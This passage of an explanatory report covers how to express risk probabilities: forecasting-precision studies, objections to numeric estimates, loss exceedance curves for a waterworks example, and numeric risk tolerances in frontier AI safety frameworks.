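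The researchers scored each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, called the Brier score. A 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and scored it again. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. If a group's score on a question rose from 0.160 to 0.200, they counted this as a 25% loss.

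They compared the official US intelligence scale with scales of seven equal categories, three categories (such as low, moderate and high confidence) and two categories (as when an analyst writes only "we assess"). The table shows the average loss of accuracy. Superforecasters are the top 2% of forecasters each year.

| Forecasters | Official US scale | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
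|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Most forecasters lost less than 1% on the official scale, which supports using words tied to ranges. But the calculation assumes that readers interpret each term as the midpoint of its range, and experiments show that many don't. The losses in the table include only the effect of the writer's rounding, not any further loss from readers misunderstanding the word.

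The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original scores were close to zero. Someone who gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. With two categories, the 2% becomes 25% and the score becomes 0.0625, 156 times as high. The superforecasters' median losses were much smaller, at 1.7% on the official scale and 141.7% with two categories. Even so, coarse categories discard the most information from the people whose estimates are most valuable. The average superforecaster could make use of about 11 categories.

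Forecasters who had an hour of training in probability, or who worked in a group, were more likely to gain from making precise estimates. Education and numeracy did not predict who gained once the researchers allowed for overall skill, so an organisation doesn't need mathematicians to benefit from precision.

Precision was worth less for more distant events. An earlier draft, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), used 764,448 of the forecasts and separated them by how long before the deadline people made them. These are the median losses, leaving out the easiest late forecasts:

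| Forecasters | Time before the deadline | Official US scale | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Up to 29 days | 1.0% | 11.7% | 42.0% |
| All | 83 days or more | 0.9% | 3.3% | 11.5% |
| Superforecasters | Up to 29 days | 5.8% | 312.3% | 757.1% |
| Superforecasters | 83 days or more | 1.3% | 21.0% | 62.7% |

### Whether the finding extends to rare catastrophes

The study shows that people predicting political events a few months ahead can make finer distinctions than words allow. It provides much less evidence about whether they can tell a 1 in 10,000 risk from a 1 in 100,000 one. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and nobody has a comparable forecasting record for catastrophes that may never happen.

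Such a difference would also barely affect the score. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the error adds (p − q)² to the expected score. Forecasting 60% when the true probability is 70% adds 0.01. Forecasting 1 in 100,000 when the true probability is 1 in 1,000 adds only about 0.000001, a ten-thousandth as much. Yet that forecast understates the expected harm a hundredfold.

The study's results for the lowest forecasts are mixed. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Jeffrey Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. The published figures support this for superforecasters, whose forecasts of 14% or less became 86% less accurate on average when rounded to seven equal categories. Across all forecasters, however, rounding slightly improved the median score for these low forecasts. Rounding can help overconfident people because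 it replaces a forecast of 0% with a more cautious one.

The case for precise numbers for rare harms therefore needs support from outside this study. The waterworks has maintenance records and can calculate failure rates from the parts of a filter, so rounding its estimates would discard information. A developer guessing how often terrorists will misuse a model would lose much less information by using a band that spans a factor of ten.

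### The case against numbers

Some organisations refuse to use numbers at all. In a 2015 memorandum, the US Defense Intelligence Agency said it "does not condone" probability percentages in its products. The usual objection to numbers is false precision. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks how a 7 in 10 chance differs from a 6 in 10 chance, apart from greater conviction. The tournament's results largely overcome this objection for ordinary political forecasts, but it still holds for a figure such as 1 in 37,000 that rests on somebody's judgement.

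Another objection to numeric estimates is that unprecedented events have no base rate. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know." Even existing statistics can go out of date quickly. Talbot points out that a law requiring smoke detectors can make ten years of fire data meaningless overnight, and AI models change faster than houses do. But an assessor with no basis for "1 in 10,000" also has no basis for "very unlikely", so it is more honest to write that nobody can estimate the probability.

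The third objection is that readers forget the uncertainty and treat a number as more scientific than it is. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 members of an online panel. Readers who saw numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information, the opposite of what critics feared. The scenarios didn't involve tiny probabilities, so the result may not hold for a figure like 1 in 1,000,000, which could reassure people too much.

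In the experiments, however, participants became more overconfident when they had to put their own judgements into numbers, especially those who were least accurate to begin with. Training may correct this. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied how 1,894 national security officials judged uncertainty and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. An organisation that starts asking for numbers should train its estimators and check their estimates against outcomes where it can, for instance on pump failures.

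Mandel and Irwin cite several studies in which people preferred to send probabilities as words but receive them as numbers. One suggested explanation is self-interest, since it is harder to show that a verbal estimate was wrong.

### Ranges and averages

The best reply to the charge of false precision is to give a range. "Very unlikely" looks the same whether the engineers know the probability to within a factor of two or a factor of a thousand, while "between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000" shows how little they know. The writer should also state how often the truth ought to fall inside the range, such as 90% of the time. Overconfident people make their ranges too narrow, so even a range can be falsely precise.

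When a decision requires a single figure, it should be the average of the possible probabilities rather than the most likely one. The intelligence analyst's calculation of 1 in 1,000,000 had a 1% chance of being badly wrong, which made the average about 1 in 10,000. Reporting only the most likely figure would therefore understate the risk about a hundredfold. Working out the average also shows where more research would help, since nearly all of the average comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

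### Loss exceedance curves

Krisper recommends replacing the risk matrix with a simulation. For the waterworks, it would work like this:

1. The engineers estimate a range for the yearly probability of each hazard and for the number of people it would put in hospital.
2. A computer draws a value from each range, then decides at random which hazards happen in one imaginary year and adds up the people in hospital.
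3. It repeats this for a great many imaginary years.
4. For each level of harm, it counts the share of years that reached or exceeded it.

Plotting these shares against the level of harm gives a loss exceedance curve. The managers draw a second curve for the risk they are willing to accept, and the plant passes if its curve is below theirs at every level of harm.

The risks from the waterworks' two main hazards can be calculated by hand. The chlorine release has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of putting 20 people in hospital. Contaminated water has a 1 in 300 chance a year, and until now the engineers have used a single figure of 400 people for its severity. Suppose they now estimate that contamination, if it happens, has a 50% chance of putting 100 people in hospital, a 40% chance of 400 and a 10% chance of 1,900, which still averages 400. The limits below apply the boundaries from the waterworks'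 grid to the whole plant.

| People in hospital in one year | Highest accepted probability | Current probability | With a second filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 300 | About 1 in 2,600 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 30,000 |

The plant now breaks two of the three limits but would meet all three with the filter. The bottom row shows the chance that contamination affects 1,900 people, which the grid leaves out when an assessor plots contamination at 400. Splitting a hazard into several entries can't improve the result, because the curve adds them together.

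This method also has drawbacks. A chlorine release would occur only about five times in 100,000 simulated years, so estimating rare harms takes millions of runs or a direct calculation. The engineers also have to specify which hazards tend to happen together. A smooth curve can make guesses look like measurements, so the report should print the estimated ranges next to it.

### Mixed tolerances for AI

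Few AI developers could draw such a curve for every risk. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) therefore propose that, in the short term, developers describe a scenario in words and set a numeric limit on its probability. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a large language model helps somebody damage critical infrastructure.

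This form avoids putting a number on severity, but its wording needs as much care as its probability. "Damage" could mean an hour without water in one village or a month without electricity across a country. The example also allows more risk than it seems to, because a 10% chance each year gives about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one such event in ten years. The chance is the same in a single year if ten developers each adopt the limit for their own models and the risks are independent.

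In the long term, Campos and colleagues would prefer a fully numeric tolerance, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage per year. This is a limit on one point of a loss exceedance curve, although they describe it as probability times severity. It is more useful than a limit on the product, because a limit of, say, $1 million a year in expected losses would permit a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $100 billion. A developer that worries about the largest losses can set limits at two or three points on the curve instead of one.

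The framework then turns the tolerance into something engineers can test by pairing a warning sign, such as a score on a hacking test, with a required level of protection. Suppose the tolerance is 1 in 1,000 a year, and experts estimate that a model with a certain score and no safeguards would have a 1 in 50 chance of causing the harm each year. Safeguards would then have to prevent at least 95% of that risk, because 1 in 1,000 is 5% of 1 in 50. A developer that can't achieve this has to stop development until it can. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, and that developers should publish their own until then.

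*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives developers credit for the mixed or fully numeric form. One developer scored 0% on both, even though it already published risk scores. The evaluation points out that this developer could easily create a tolerance by naming the score it won't exceed. That limit would be only as meaningful as the scores themselves. A limit such as "X% chance of Y" deaths or economic damage would be better, according to the evaluation.

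*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts who met at Oxford advised developers to quantify a risk where they can, use scenarios where they can't, and rely on capabilities alone only if scenarios don't work either. Cyber attacks are a good place to start with numbers, because there is already a baseline of attacks, organisations report many incidents, and small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones. Harm to fundamental rights may never fit a numeric scale. For such risks, the highest tier could be a complete harmful scenario and the lower tiers could be partial versions of it.

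The experts would switch to qualitative methods when the error bars on an estimate are "unacceptably large". Whether they are too large depends on the limit. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, a range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 20,000 is precise enough, because all of it falls below the limit. A range from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500 is much narrower but includes the limit, so it doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable. The experts also recommend a safety buffer that grows with the measurement error and the seriousness of the risk. With the same limit, a developer whose estimates could be ten times too low might accept only estimated risks of 1 in 10,000 or less.

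### What each form needs and when it suits

| Form | What it needs | What it loses | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined words | A writer's judgement | Any way to compare the risk with a limit | A first discussion of which hazards to study |
| Words tied to ranges | An agreed scale, printed beside each use | The position within the range, and the meaning for readers who ignore the scale | Reports for many readers, and risks that people discuss aloud |
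| Numeric bands | Estimates accurate to about the width of a band | The position within the band | Long lists of rare harms with rough estimates |
| Point estimates with distributions | Data or a model of the hazard, time and trained estimators | Little information, but speed and simplicity | Risks near a limit, expensive safeguards and totals |

The choice between the two middle rows depends mostly on whether the words are useful enough to include. Mandel and Irwin describe an experiment on the side effects of a cancer treatment, in which some people read a word with a number, such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10", and others read only the number. Both groups overestimated the risk, but those who saw the word overestimated it far more. A company that never needs to say its risk levels aloud can leave the words out.

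An organisation can use different forms for different hazards. The waterworks could sort all its hazards into numeric bands, then have its engineers estimate distributions for those in the band next to the limit. The engineers wouldn't have to run a costly simulation for every loose handrail, and a decision about chlorine wouldn't depend on one coarse category.

An organization can also keep numbers internally and publish words. According to the 2015 draft, internal numbers are valuable even if analysts report in words, because they make small changes easier to record. An analyst who moves from 30% to 32% would still write "unlikely", and several such changes could go unnoticed. Likewise, if an AI developer builds five models, each 50% riskier than the one before, the fifth is about five times as risky as the first, but every report might still call the risk "very low".
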